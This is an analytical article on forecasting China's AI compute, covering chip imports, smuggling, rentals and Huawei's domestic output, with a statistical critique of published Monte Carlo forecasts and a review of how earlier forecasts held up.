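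The United States has offered China a better chip than the H20, but China has kept about 600,000 of them waiting in Hong Kong. Together they would provide two thirds as much compute as Epoch expects Huawei to produce this year. McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing H20s as a negotiating tactic to get better chips, which now looks wrong. The Chinese government evidently thinks large imports would harm its chipmakers or leave the country too dependent, and is willing to go without a lot of compute to avoid that. This supports Huang's claim that imports matter to China's chip industry. But it also means American permission to sell can't slow that industry much, because China can close the market again.

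The history of the controls doesn't settle the dispute either. Chinese companies put much more effort into their own chips after October 2022, but the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in the same period and had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips. Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown if Nvidia's chips had stayed on sale and the other restrictions had remained.

We can still calculate how large the long-run effect would have to be. Suppose a country makes 900,000 H100e this year and would increase its output by 50% a year if it imported nothing. If it imports 600,000 H100e every year from now on, its own output grows more slowly. The table compares a small slowdown with a large one.

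| Years of imports | Total imported (H100e) | Output lost if growth slows to 48% | Output lost if growth slows to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 million | 0.02 million | 0.09 million |
| 3 | 1.8 million | 0.19 million | 0.92 million |
| 4 | 2.4 million | 0.43 million | 2.0 million |
| 5 | 3.0 million | 0.87 million | 4.0 million |

The large slowdown leaves the country ahead for four years and behind in the fifth, while the small one leaves it more than 2 million H100e ahead after five years. A loss of ten percentage points a year seems too large while equipment and memory limit Chinese output, so imports probably add to the stock for at least the next few years. A larger loss would be more plausible if Chinese fabs overcame those limits and began to compete for customers.

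### How a ban affects the other channels

When companies can't buy a chip legally, some smuggle it, rent it abroad or buy a domestic one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, because data centres there could serve Chinese customers. *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, reports that Huawei's 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's B200, which is five times as fast at arithmetic, and relays the view that the similar prices could encourage more smuggling.

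Forecasters who estimate each channel separately will overstate what a ban achieves. Suppose a ban removes 500,000 H100e of legal imports, and in the same year smugglers bring in an extra 100,000 and companies rent an extra 150,000 abroad. The stock inside the country ends the year 400,000 H100e smaller than it would have been without the ban, but the compute available to its companies is only 250,000 H100e smaller. If the ban also persuades the government to pay for new fabs, domestic chips will make up part of that loss a few years later.

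The channels can also rise or fall together. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, and the US Commerce Department released a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies through data centres in third countries. Most companies had treated such rentals as legal, but the department now says they have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". If the US government enforces it, Chinese companies could lose much of the million H100e they rent just as legal imports dwindle.

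A ban on legal sales alone tends to increase smuggling and renting, while a wider crackdown can reduce all three foreign sources and leave only domestic chips. A forecast that estimates legal imports separately for each policy should therefore do the same for smuggling, renting and domestic chips. Sampling each channel independently would produce implausible combinations, such as unlimited legal sales of Nvidia's best chips alongside record smuggling of the same chips.

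## How are uncertain inputs combined into one forecast?

Forecasters usually combine separate estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's smuggling simulation). The middle result is the median forecast, and the range of the central 90% of results is the 90% interval. More runs reduce the random noise in the result but don't correct errors in the inputs.

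Erich Grunewald's early 2026 forecast uses most of the common techniques. He estimated how much compute China would acquire that year through four channels and left out rented chips because their users don't own them.

| Channel | Median (B300-equivalents) | Median ÷ total median | Share Grunewald states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 230,000 | 72% | about 60% |
| Domestic production | 40,000 | 13% | about 25% |
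| Smuggling | 20,000 | 6% | the rest, with proxy fabrication |
| Proxy fabrication | 2,000 | 1% | |
| Total | 320,000 (90% interval 150,000 to 600,000) | | |

IFP counts an H200 as about 0.263 of a B300. At that rate the total is 1.2 million H100e, or two thirds of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. Grunewald calls his estimates quite rough.

### One run of the simulation

Grunewald used squigglepy, a library for the programming language Python. Its documentation, *Squiggle programming language for intuitive probabilistic estimation features in Python*, shows that a forecaster can describe an input just by typing the two ends of a 90% interval. Most inputs of this kind get a lognormal distribution, which can't go below zero and treats half and double the median as equally likely errors. For an interval from L to U,

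*median = √(L × U)  and  mean = median × e^(σ²/2),  where σ = ln(U ÷ L) ÷ 3.29*

An input between 1 and 10 has a median of 3.2 and a mean of 4.0. The mean is higher because the high draws lie further from the median than the low ones.

In each run, the computer does roughly the following:

1. It picks a policy for legal imports. China imports up to the US cap in 70% of runs, some other amount in 20%, and almost nothing in 10%.
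2. It draws a supply of HBM, giving equal weight to two sources that disagree, and a supply of logic dies.
3. It works out how many chips each supply would allow and keeps the smaller number.
4. It adds a small amount for proxy fabrication.
5. It adds smuggled compute equal to about 10% of everything else.

Step 1 is a mixture, a weighted choice between several distributions. Since 70% of runs end at the cap, the cap is also the median. The estimated cap of 890,000 H200s is 234,000 B300-equivalents at IFP's conversion rate, close to Grunewald's 230,000.

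The cap is itself an estimate. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Nvidia chips of the H100 and H200 generation sold by the end of 2025. It assumes that 2 million were H200s and that 85% of those went to American customers, takes half of the result, and adds a little for AMD's chips. If only 1.5 million were H200s, the cap falls to about 680,000, and imports would fall by almost a quarter in most of Grunewald's runs. The 20% branch also covers real possibilities, such as a limit for each company, which American officials were discussing in March 2026 according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). With ten approved buyers, a limit of 75,000 each would allow 750,000 chips.

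Step 3 has to happen inside each run. Suppose the supplies of dies and memory are each equally likely to be enough for 200,000 or 600,000 chips, independently of each other. Output reaches 600,000 only when both supplies are high, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average output is 300,000. A forecaster who compares only the average supplies, which are both enough for 400,000 chips, will predict 400,000. The error is small in Grunewald's forecast because he expects so many dies that memory is nearly always the limit.

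### Why the medians don't add up

Grunewald's four medians sum to 292,000, but the median of his total is 320,000. The two figures are consistent because the medians of skewed quantities usually don't add up to the median of their total. For example, if two sources of chips are each equally likely to supply 10, 40 or 100, both medians are 40. These sum to 80, but the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is 110. Means do add up, so the mean total is 100, the sum of the two sources' means of 50.

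The stated shares differ from the ratios of the medians for a similar reason. Domestic production has a median of 40,000, but its stated share, a quarter of the total, is 80,000, the figure given earlier for Chinese-made Ascends. Grunewald's shares make more sense as ratios of means. The 10% of runs with almost no imports lower the mean of legal imports, perhaps to about 207,000 if the "other amount" averages close to the cap. If that is 60% of the mean total, the total averages 345,000 and domestic production averages 86,000, about twice its median. Smuggling and proxy fabrication together average about 52,000, also more than twice their medians.

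Widely differing HBM estimates could easily explain a domestic mean of that size. SemiAnalysis forecasts 2 million stacks. If the other source allows for 7 million, the two estimates support 35,000 and 123,000 B300-equivalents, which average 79,000. These conversions count a 910C as 0.2 of a B300, to match IFP's rate for the H200. Using 16-bit speeds would raise that rate to 0.3 and make the totals 50% higher for the same chips. One reader asked Grunewald to publish a conversion table so that his figures would be easier to compare with reports that give only the number of chips.

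Multiplying uncertain inputs stretches the upper tail further. The calculation of a fab's output multiplies four inputs. If they are independent and lognormal, and each could be half or double its median, the output could be a quarter or four times its median, and its mean is 43% above the median. Multiplying the four high values together would give sixteen times the median, but independent inputs are rarely all high at once. Epoch AI says this compounding makes its resale estimate of smuggling higher than its diversion estimate.

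### What if there are no legal imports?

Grunewald sets smuggling at about a tenth of other compute, so smuggling falls in the forecast when a government blocks legal imports. But a ban is more likely to increase smuggling, as Grunewald acknowledges.

The 10% comes from a CNAS study he co-wrote. The study estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40%. Their share of the inference compute was only 6%, because China was also buying H20s. A ratio from one year can't show how smuggling responds when the other channels change.

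The table shows the recalculated total for a year without legal imports, including 2,000 B300-equivalents from proxy fabrication. It shows domestic production both at its median and at the 80,000 implied by the stated share.

| Smuggling in a year without legal imports | Smuggled (B300-equivalents) | Total if domestic output is 40,000 | Total if domestic output is 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of other compute | 4,000 to 8,000 | 46,000 | 90,000 |
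| Same as Grunewald's median | 20,000 | 62,000 | 102,000 |
| ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 | 82,000 | 124,000 | 164,000 |
| Epoch's estimate for 2025 | 126,000 | 168,000 | 208,000 |

With the medians and the 10% rule, China acquires 299,000 B300-equivalents when imports reach the cap and 46,000 when they are zero, so an import ban removes 85% of the new compute. If smuggling returns to Epoch's level for 2025, the ban removes 44%. The forecast therefore probably makes a ban look far more effective than it would be.

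Smugglers may not be able to respond so freely in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* reports that buyers considered smuggled chips after China held up legal H200s, as economic reasoning would predict. But The Next Web (2026) reports that a crackdown on smuggling then cut off much of the supply. The price of a server with eight B300s rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million by April, which suggests that buyers wanted more smuggled chips than they could get. The second and third rows therefore look more realistic for 2026 than the fourth.

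A forecaster could correct the model by assuming that smuggling falls as legal imports rise. For example, smugglers might bring in 126,000 B300-equivalents when legal imports are zero and 20,000 when imports reach the cap. Each 100 units of legal imports would then replace about 46 units of smuggled compute, and the total would range from 168,000 to 292,000 instead of from 46,000 to 299,000.

The 10% branch also casts doubt on the lower limit of the published 90% interval, which is 150,000. Half of the runs in that branch should end below about 46,000, and most should end below 150,000. That would put 8 or 9% of all runs below the lower limit, when only 5% should be. Either "almost nothing" still includes substantial imports, or the lower limit should be nearer 50,000.

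### Averaging sources or choosing between them

When two sources disagree, a forecaster can average them or draw from one of them at random in each run. CNAS averages two sources to estimate China's domestic output for 2026. SemiAnalysis had forecast 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Bloomberg had reported 600,000 plus 100,000 of a stronger planned chip, the 910D. These are equivalent to about 228,000 and 556,000 H200s, and CNAS uses their average of 390,000. Averaging makes sense if both sources are noisy measurements of the same thing, but SemiAnalysis bases its lower figure on a shortage of HBM. If the shortage is as bad as SemiAnalysis thinks, output will be near 228,000, and if Huawei finds enough memory, it could be near 556,000. Output could also be near the average, though neither source predicts that.

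Choosing a source at random in each run keeps both possibilities and produces what statisticians call a linear pool. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a linear pool can have several peaks even when each original distribution has only one. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that pooling tends to widen the spread. This often helps, because individual forecasters tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

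Epoch took a weighted average of its two estimates of smuggled compute, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging raised the median and narrowed the interval. The table compares Epoch's result with what two other methods would give. The last two rows use equal weights.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion estimate alone | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
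| Resale estimate alone | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Average a draw from each (Epoch) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Choose one estimate in each run | about 620,000 | 200,000 to 2.0 million |
| Average the medians and the limits | 615,000 | 205,000 to 1.95 million |

Averaging independent draws narrows the interval because a high draw from one estimate is usually paired with a less extreme draw from the other. Epoch's lower limit of 290,000 is 40% above the lower limits from the other two methods. The choice between methods should depend on how the errors arise. Epoch's two estimates are only partly independent, so the wider intervals seem safer.

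Sometimes neither source is right, or the forecaster has misunderstood how the trade works. CNAS's smuggling model assigns a 5% chance to its whole framework being wrong and draws the results of those runs from a wide range of outcomes. This barely changes the median, but it allows extreme results that the main model would rule out.

### Errors that move together

A simulation that draws every input independently lets high and low errors cancel. Koellner (2023), in *Spread Thin*, warns cost estimators that this makes totals look too certain, especially when they split a project into many small items. The same thing happens when a forecaster splits chip supply by company, quarter and model. For a total made of n equal parts,

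*uncertainty of the total = uncertainty of one part × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)*

where both uncertainties are percentages and ρ is the correlation between any two parts. If ten parts are each uncertain by 50%, the total is uncertain by 16% with no correlation, by 30% with a correlation of 0.3, and by 50% if all the errors move together. A forecaster who leaves out even a modest correlation can therefore publish an interval half as wide as it should be.

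When Epoch modelled smuggling in 2025, it split the year into periods before, during and after the H20 ban. Independent draws for the three periods gave a narrower distribution than a single draw for the whole of 2024, even though splitting the year added no information about the market. To correct this, Epoch multiplied all three periods by one shared random factor, with a 90% range that ran from dividing the year's total by about 2.3 to multiplying it by the same amount. It chose this range so that the relative uncertainty for 2025 matched that for 2024.

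Correlation can also make a total more certain, if one channel tends to rise when another falls. Grunewald's 10% rule wrongly makes smuggling rise and fall with imports, so his total varies more with import policy than it should.

Forecasts that use the same source can also share its errors. Grunewald's wafer capacity and one of his two HBM figures come from Patel and colleagues, and SemiAnalysis' forecast of Ascend production accounts for half of CNAS's estimate of domestic output. CNAS's H200 cap depends on Epoch's sales data, and IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* repeats the 890,000 figure. Epoch and ChinaTalk both based their smuggling estimates partly on CNAS's. Epoch also thanks Grunewald, his CNAS co-author Tim Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for comments on its smuggling report. These researchers have good reason to use each other's work because so little data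 exists, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

When several inputs depend on the same source, a forecaster should draw that source's error once in each simulation run and apply it to all of them. For example, if Epoch has overstated Nvidia's sales, the estimates of both the H200 cap and past imports are probably too high.

The ranges for individual inputs may also be too narrow. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, says that experts' lowest and highest values have been shown to cover only 60 to 85% of possible outcomes. If Grunewald's interval of 150,000 to 600,000 had only a 70% chance of containing the answer, a 90% interval of the same shape would run from about 100,000 to 900,000.

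### Which input matters most?

The easiest way to see how much each input affects the forecast is to change one at a time. The table does this for a simplified version of Grunewald's model. That version adds the medians for imports, domestic output and proxy fabrication, then adds 10% for smuggling, which gives a starting total of 299,000. The high value for imports is CNAS's estimate of what China could buy if the US government allowed every chip the new rule covers (2.3 million H200-equivalents). The ranges for packaging yield and proxy fabrication are illustrative.

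| Input | Low and high values | Total (B300-equivalents) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0 and 600,000 | 46,000 to 706,000 | 660,000 |
| Smuggling as a share of other compute | 1% and 40% | 275,000 to 381,000 | 106,000 |
| HBM stacks | 2 million and 7 million | 294,000 to 391,000 | 97,000 |
| Proxy fabrication | 0 and 20,000 | 297,000 to 319,000 | 22,000 |
| Packaging yield | 60% and 80% | 293,000 to 305,000 | 13,000 |
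| Logic dies | 825,000 and 9.4 million | 299,000 | 0 |

Import policy affects the forecast six times as much as any other input. The sales Nvidia reported by October suggest that China had received H200s equivalent to only 17,000 to 25,000 B300s, close to the low value in the first row.

The ranking of inputs depends on the range given to each, so a forecaster who is overconfident about an input can make it look unimportant. The ranking also depends on the starting point. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that changing one input at a time works poorly for nonlinear models, in which the effect of one input depends on the others. A forecast is nonlinear in this way if it takes the smaller of two supplies or sets smuggling as a percentage of everything else.

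This is why the zero for logic dies is misleading. At the starting point, memory limits the number of chips so tightly that even 825,000 dies are enough. If China had 7 million HBM stacks, cutting the dies from 9.4 million to 825,000 would lower the total by about 71,000. Smuggling has the opposite problem. Varying it as a share of other compute changes the total by 106,000 when imports are at the cap, but by only 16,000 when there are no imports, because there is then much less other compute.

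These mistakes are common outside chip forecasting too. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed published studies and found many that changed one input at a time without showing that their models were linear. It recommends checking the relative importance of inputs with scatterplots or regression. A Monte Carlo simulation provides the data for this, since every run records its inputs and the resulting total.

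Ranking the inputs separately for each import policy also helps with a model like Grunewald's. When imports are zero, raising the HBM supply from 2 million to 7 million stacks more than triples the total, from 41,000 to 138,000. Smuggling matters about as much without the 10% rule, since Epoch's 2025 level would add 126,000. Import policy has the largest effect on the overall forecast, but if a ban is already in force, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from HBM supply and smuggling.

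## How have earlier forecasts held up?

Huawei publishes no audited production figures, so nobody can check forecasts of its output against the true number. After the company's annual conference this autumn, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claimed that by Huawei's own estimate its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news article, reports that Huawei gave no sales figures with the claim. IDC had counted more Nvidia chips than Huawei chips in the first half of the year.

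Estimates differ even for years that have already ended. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman relayed a report that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. Six weeks later, Patel and colleagues put that year's shipments at 507,000 Ascends, most of them 910Bs.

Old forecasts can only be compared with later estimates. The most detailed come from Epoch AI, which estimated in September 2026 that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is partly a forecast, since half of it comes from a report of what Huawei planned to ship.

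### The record for 2025 and 2026

The lowest forecast came from the US government. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year was "at or below 200,000" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025; quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*).

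By December the administration was using a far higher number. According to a Bloomberg report on the decision to allow H200 sales, cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), officials had considered estimates that Huawei's 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026.

Bloomberg's sources had given lower figures in September, in a story that Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The sources expected about 300,000 910Cs in 2025 and 600,000 in 2026, plus 100,000 of a new chip with four logic dies. In December 2025, McGuire used a median case and a high case for each year, and called the high case "very aggressive".

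| Year forecast | Made in | Forecaster | Forecast (chips) | Epoch's later estimate | Later estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | June 2025 | Kessler | at most 200,000 | 800,000 | at least 4 |
| 2025 | July 2025 | Blablová and Rahman, citing a reported target | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 |
| 2025 | September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 800,000 | 1 |
| 2025 | September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | 300,000 (910Cs only) | 610,000 (910Cs only) | 2 |
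| 2025 | December 2025 | McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 |
| 2025 | December 2025 | McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1 |
| 2026 | September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 | 1.5 million | 5 to 6 |
| 2026 | September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | 700,000 | 1.5 million | 2.1 |
| 2026 | December 2025 | US officials | "a few million" | 1.5 million | about 0.5 |
| 2026 | December 2025 | McGuire, median case | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 |
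| 2026 | December 2025 | McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.5 million | 0.75 |

The ratio for US officials reads "a few million" as 3 million.

Kessler may have meant only chips with Chinese-made dies. Much of Huawei's 2025 output used TSMC dies, and JP Morgan's estimate of 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies implies only about 300,000 two-die chips. But he didn't say so. Patel and colleagues, who thought SMIC was making far more dies than JP Morgan estimated, called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

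The officials who gave the December figure may have made the opposite mistake and counted dies without checking whether Huawei had enough memory for them. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die, so "a few million" is a reasonable estimate under that assumption. The government's figure rose more than tenfold in six months, and both figures suited the policy that officials were defending at the time. In June they were answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, and in December they were explaining why Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China.

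McGuire described his high case for 2025, 800,000 chips, as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He credited SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. That range is close to what SemiAnalysis forecast in September for 2026, so he may have mixed up the years.

### The fall that didn't happen

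Patel and colleagues made the most accurate forecast for 2025 but the least accurate for 2026. They expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and have about 2 million Chinese-made stacks to use in 2026, which would cut its output by almost two thirds. But IDC estimates that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, about twice what Patel and colleagues had forecast for the full year.

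Huawei's expected revenue also rules out a collapse in chip output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in the spring that the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it had already received. If that revenue came from 300,000 chips, each would bring in $40,000, more than twice the price of a 910C. At 2025 revenue per chip, $12 billion would mean about 1.28 million chips.

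The revenue figure also raises some doubt about Epoch's estimate. At September's prices, 1.5 million Ascends would sell for about $28 billion, more than double the revenue Huawei expected in the spring. Prices and orders have risen since then, but Huawei may also ship fewer chips than Epoch estimates. If it made only half of the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs it planned, its total would be about 1.1 million, still around four times the SemiAnalysis forecast.

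Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis made their forecast on the condition that no more foreign memory reached Huawei. They expected Chinese-made HBM to supply 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to the 240,000 that Epoch expects. Two errors seem to have cancelled out. CXMT's memory output looks lower than SemiAnalysis forecast, but the chip that uses it, the 950DT, needs four stacks instead of eight.

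More than half of the other 1.26 million chips in Epoch's estimate are 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM. The rest use leftover foreign HBM stacks or depend on smuggling.

Patel and colleagues had considered all of these sources. They warned that smuggling might continue after the route they had exposed was closed, but they dismissed slower memory as a source. Ten days after their report came out, Huawei published a roadmap that included the 950PR. The chip was in mass production by early 2026, so its design must have been well advanced when Patel and colleagues wrote their report.

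Patel and colleagues also based a political forecast on the memory shortage they expected. China was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 at the time, and they predicted that it would reverse this policy as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM. They thought Nvidia and AMD would then have practically no competition in China. But Huawei found other memory, and the Chinese government went on restricting imports. Their forecast of legal imports had relied on their mistaken forecast of Huawei's memory supply.

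Bloomberg's sources knew Huawei's plans but were also wrong about what it would build. They described two products for 2026, the 910C and a chip with four dies, totaling 1.6 million dies. Epoch's 1.5 million chips have two dies each, so they need about 3 million dies before packaging losses. By the spring of 2026, Huawei was planning to ship more 950PRs than all the chips in Bloomberg's September report combined. A leaked plan is good evidence of what a company intends, but Huawei changed its plans within months.

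### Why McGuire's ratios lasted

McGuire mainly compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's. In his high case, Huawei produced about 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Epoch's later figures for 2026 are 880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which is a ratio of 3.8%.

His 2025 ratio also looks about right. The Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis counted that year equal about 550,000 H100e. Nvidia made about 4.5 million chips, and McGuire reports that about 80% were Blackwells, so its output was 9 to 10 million H100e. Huawei therefore produced about 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

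The 2026 ratio owes something to luck. McGuire's 2 million Huawei chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, equal about 1.27 million H100e, which is 44% more than Epoch's estimate. If that was 4% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would make about 32 million H100e, which is 38% more than Epoch's estimate. Since both numbers were too high by a similar proportion, the ratio between them was close. (Elsewhere in the same article he puts the 2026 ratio at about 5%, which would imply 25 million for Nvidia.)

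McGuire used the ratios to argue that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, and for that argument a large error in the number of Ascends hardly matters. In his median case Huawei makes half as many chips, and its output is under 3% of Nvidia's instead of 4%. But the two cases differ by about 630,000 H100e, more than a third of all the compute inside China at the end of 2025. That difference is too large to ignore when forecasting China's stock, so the accuracy of his ratios is little help for that purpose.

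### A good total from the wrong parts

Erich Grunewald's forecast of China's new compute in 2026 has errors that are easy to miss. His median for domestic production equals about 150,000 H100e, but the share he states implies about 300,000. Epoch's estimate is 880,000, three to six times those figures.

A larger assumed supply of HBM would not have closed this gap. Huawei would have needed about 13 million stacks in one year to reach 880,000 H100e with 910Cs alone, at a packaging yield of 70%. That is as many as China had stockpiled from foreign suppliers before the controls. A model in which every Ascend needs HBM could hardly have produced the later estimate, however wide its range for CXMT's output.

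Grunewald expected most of the new compute to come from legally imported H200s. The US government approved almost as many chips as he had assumed, but few of them arrived. In August, TrendForce's supplier checks still found that successful deliveries were "highly uncertain", and by October China had probably received only about a tenth of Grunewald's median forecast of 230,000 B300-equivalents.

Grunewald's total may still prove accurate, because Huawei seems to have roughly made up for the imports that didn't arrive. Epoch's estimate for Huawei equals about 231,000 B300s at the rate IFP uses for the H200. Adding the H200s that arrived, Grunewald's small allowance for proxy fabrication, and smuggling between his median and Epoch's level for 2025 gives a total of 270,000 to 380,000, compared with his median of 320,000.

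The forecast does well on its total, but its parts matter for predicting the following year. Most of China's new compute came from Huawei, so a forecast for 2027 depends much more on how many 950s the company can make than on licences. If most had come from H200s, the forecast would depend mainly on licences, and Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping would have cut off the main supply. Forecasters should publish a number for each channel, as Grunewald did, so that readers can check each one.

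### How wide should the intervals be?

Leaving out McGuire's high cases, the table has nine forecasts, and their median error is a factor of two. If forecast errors follow a lognormal distribution and half of them are smaller than a factor of two, then

*σ = ln 2 ÷ 0.674 ≈ 1.03, and the 90% interval runs from the forecast ÷ 5.4 to the forecast × 5.4*

For a central estimate of 300,000 chips, this gives an interval of 55,000 to 1.6 million, which just includes Epoch's estimate for 2026. Grunewald's interval for his total, 150,000 to 600,000 B300-equivalents, allows for an error of only about a factor of two either way. A total should have a narrower interval than its parts if their errors are independent, but the result fell inside his narrow interval partly because two large errors almost cancelled out.

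Nine forecasts are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because analysts and officials read each other's work and the same press reports. Epoch's estimates could also be wrong. The factor of 5.4 is therefore very rough, but it is a better starting point than an interval based only on how uncertain the forecaster feels about each input.

A very wide interval is also a crude way to allow for a specific possibility, such as a new chip that avoids the scarce part. A forecaster can include that possibility directly. If someone in September 2025 had accepted the SemiAnalysis forecast of about 275,000 chips, but added a 30% chance that Huawei would also ship 750,000 chips that don't use HBM, the median would have stayed the same. The average would have risen to 500,000 and the upper end of the 90% interval to about a million. This forecast would still have been too low, but readers would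 have known that output might rise instead of fall.

Seven of the nine forecasts were lower than Epoch's later estimate, one matched it, and only the US officials' "few million" was higher. This may be partly because analysts add up the sources of chips and memory they know about, so any source they miss or dismiss makes the total too low. An interval for Chinese production should therefore extend further above the central estimate than below it. For legal imports, the interval should extend further below the central estimate when that estimate is the American cap, because the Chinese government or Nvidia can stop shipments at any time, while exceeding the cap would require a new decision by the US government.

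## How fast could China's stock grow by 2030?

China's stock of AI compute probably grew by two thirds or more in 2026, to about 3.2 million H100e. That pace will be hard to repeat in 2027, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out and Chinese HBM is only beginning to replace it.

The table applies the stock-and-flow identity to 2026, starting from ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025. The three columns differ only in how much compute smugglers brought in.

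| H100e | Little smuggling | Middle | As much as Epoch estimates for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 1,819,000 | 1,819,000 | 1,819,000 |
| Losses (5%) | −91,000 | −91,000 | −91,000 |
| Legal imports of H200s | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 80,000 | 300,000 | 480,000 |
| Huawei | 880,000 | 880,000 | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
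| Stock at the end of 2026 | 3,018,000 | 3,238,000 | 3,418,000 |
| Growth | 66% | 78% | 88% |

The 880,000 for Huawei is Epoch AI's median estimate. The figure for other designers is rougher. IDC's count for the first half of the year includes about 740,000 chips from companies other than Nvidia and Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures imply that the smaller Chinese designers' chips average 0.17 H100e each, so those 740,000 chips come to about 125,000 H100e in six months, or 250,000 in a year at the same rate.

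Huawei's output affects the growth forecast more than smuggling does. If Huawei made only half of the 950PRs it planned, growth would fall by ten percentage points in every column. The table's assumption that Huawei's chips stay in China also seems safe. According to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, the company plans no large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home.

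The government's figures rose by about a million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. The middle column adds 1.06 million over nine months, assuming chips arrived evenly through the year. The match is encouraging, although the official increase probably includes some older data centres.

### A growing stock and a shrinking share

At the end of 2025, China held about 9% of a world stock of roughly 20 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026, more than the existing world stock. Together with Chinese designers' output, that would bring the world total to at least 44 million and reduce China's share to about 7%, even though China's stock would grow by 78%.

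To keep its share at 9%, China would have needed to grow its stock by about 120%, to 4 million H100e, by the end of 2026. Its real share is probably below 7%, because the calculation leaves out everything that Google, AMD and other foreign designers made in 2026.

Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting the stock or the share. A Chinese developer planning a training run cares how many chips it can get, and that number is rising fast, but comparing China's capacity with America's requires the share.

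### What Chinese memory allows in 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI projects how many Ascends Huawei could make if all its HBM came from CXMT and XMC. The projection uses SemiAnalysis' forecasts of CXMT's wafer capacity and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. The table adds the number of wafers that end up in finished chips each year, calculated with the five-month delay used earlier for 2026.

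| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| CXMT's HBM wafers in the year's finished chips | 111,000 | 385,000 | 726,000 |
| Huawei's output from Chinese HBM (H100e) | 121,000 | about 400,000 | just under 1 million |
| Nvidia's output (H100e) | 23 million | | nearly 100 million |

Huawei's 2027 figure is an interpolation that assumes CXMT steadily gets more memory from each wafer. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows eightfold in two years, but in 2028 it is still about 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch's intervals are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much.

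More wafers explain only part of the eightfold growth. In this projection, Huawei's 2028 chip is the Ascend 960, which has 288 GB of HBM and is about as fast as an H100. Just under a million of these chips need about 280 million GB of HBM, twelve times as much as the 950DTs that Epoch expects to be made with Chinese memory in 2026. The number of wafers supplying Huawei grows only about sixfold, so each wafer has to yield about twice as much usable memory.

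That looks possible. CXMT's current HBM3E yield, the share of its input that becomes usable memory, is 20 to 30%. According to Tom's Hardware, its newest production process fits at least 50% more memory dies on a wafer than the one used for its HBM3 samples. CXMT would need a yield of about 35% if it moved HBM to the newer process, or about 50% if it didn't.

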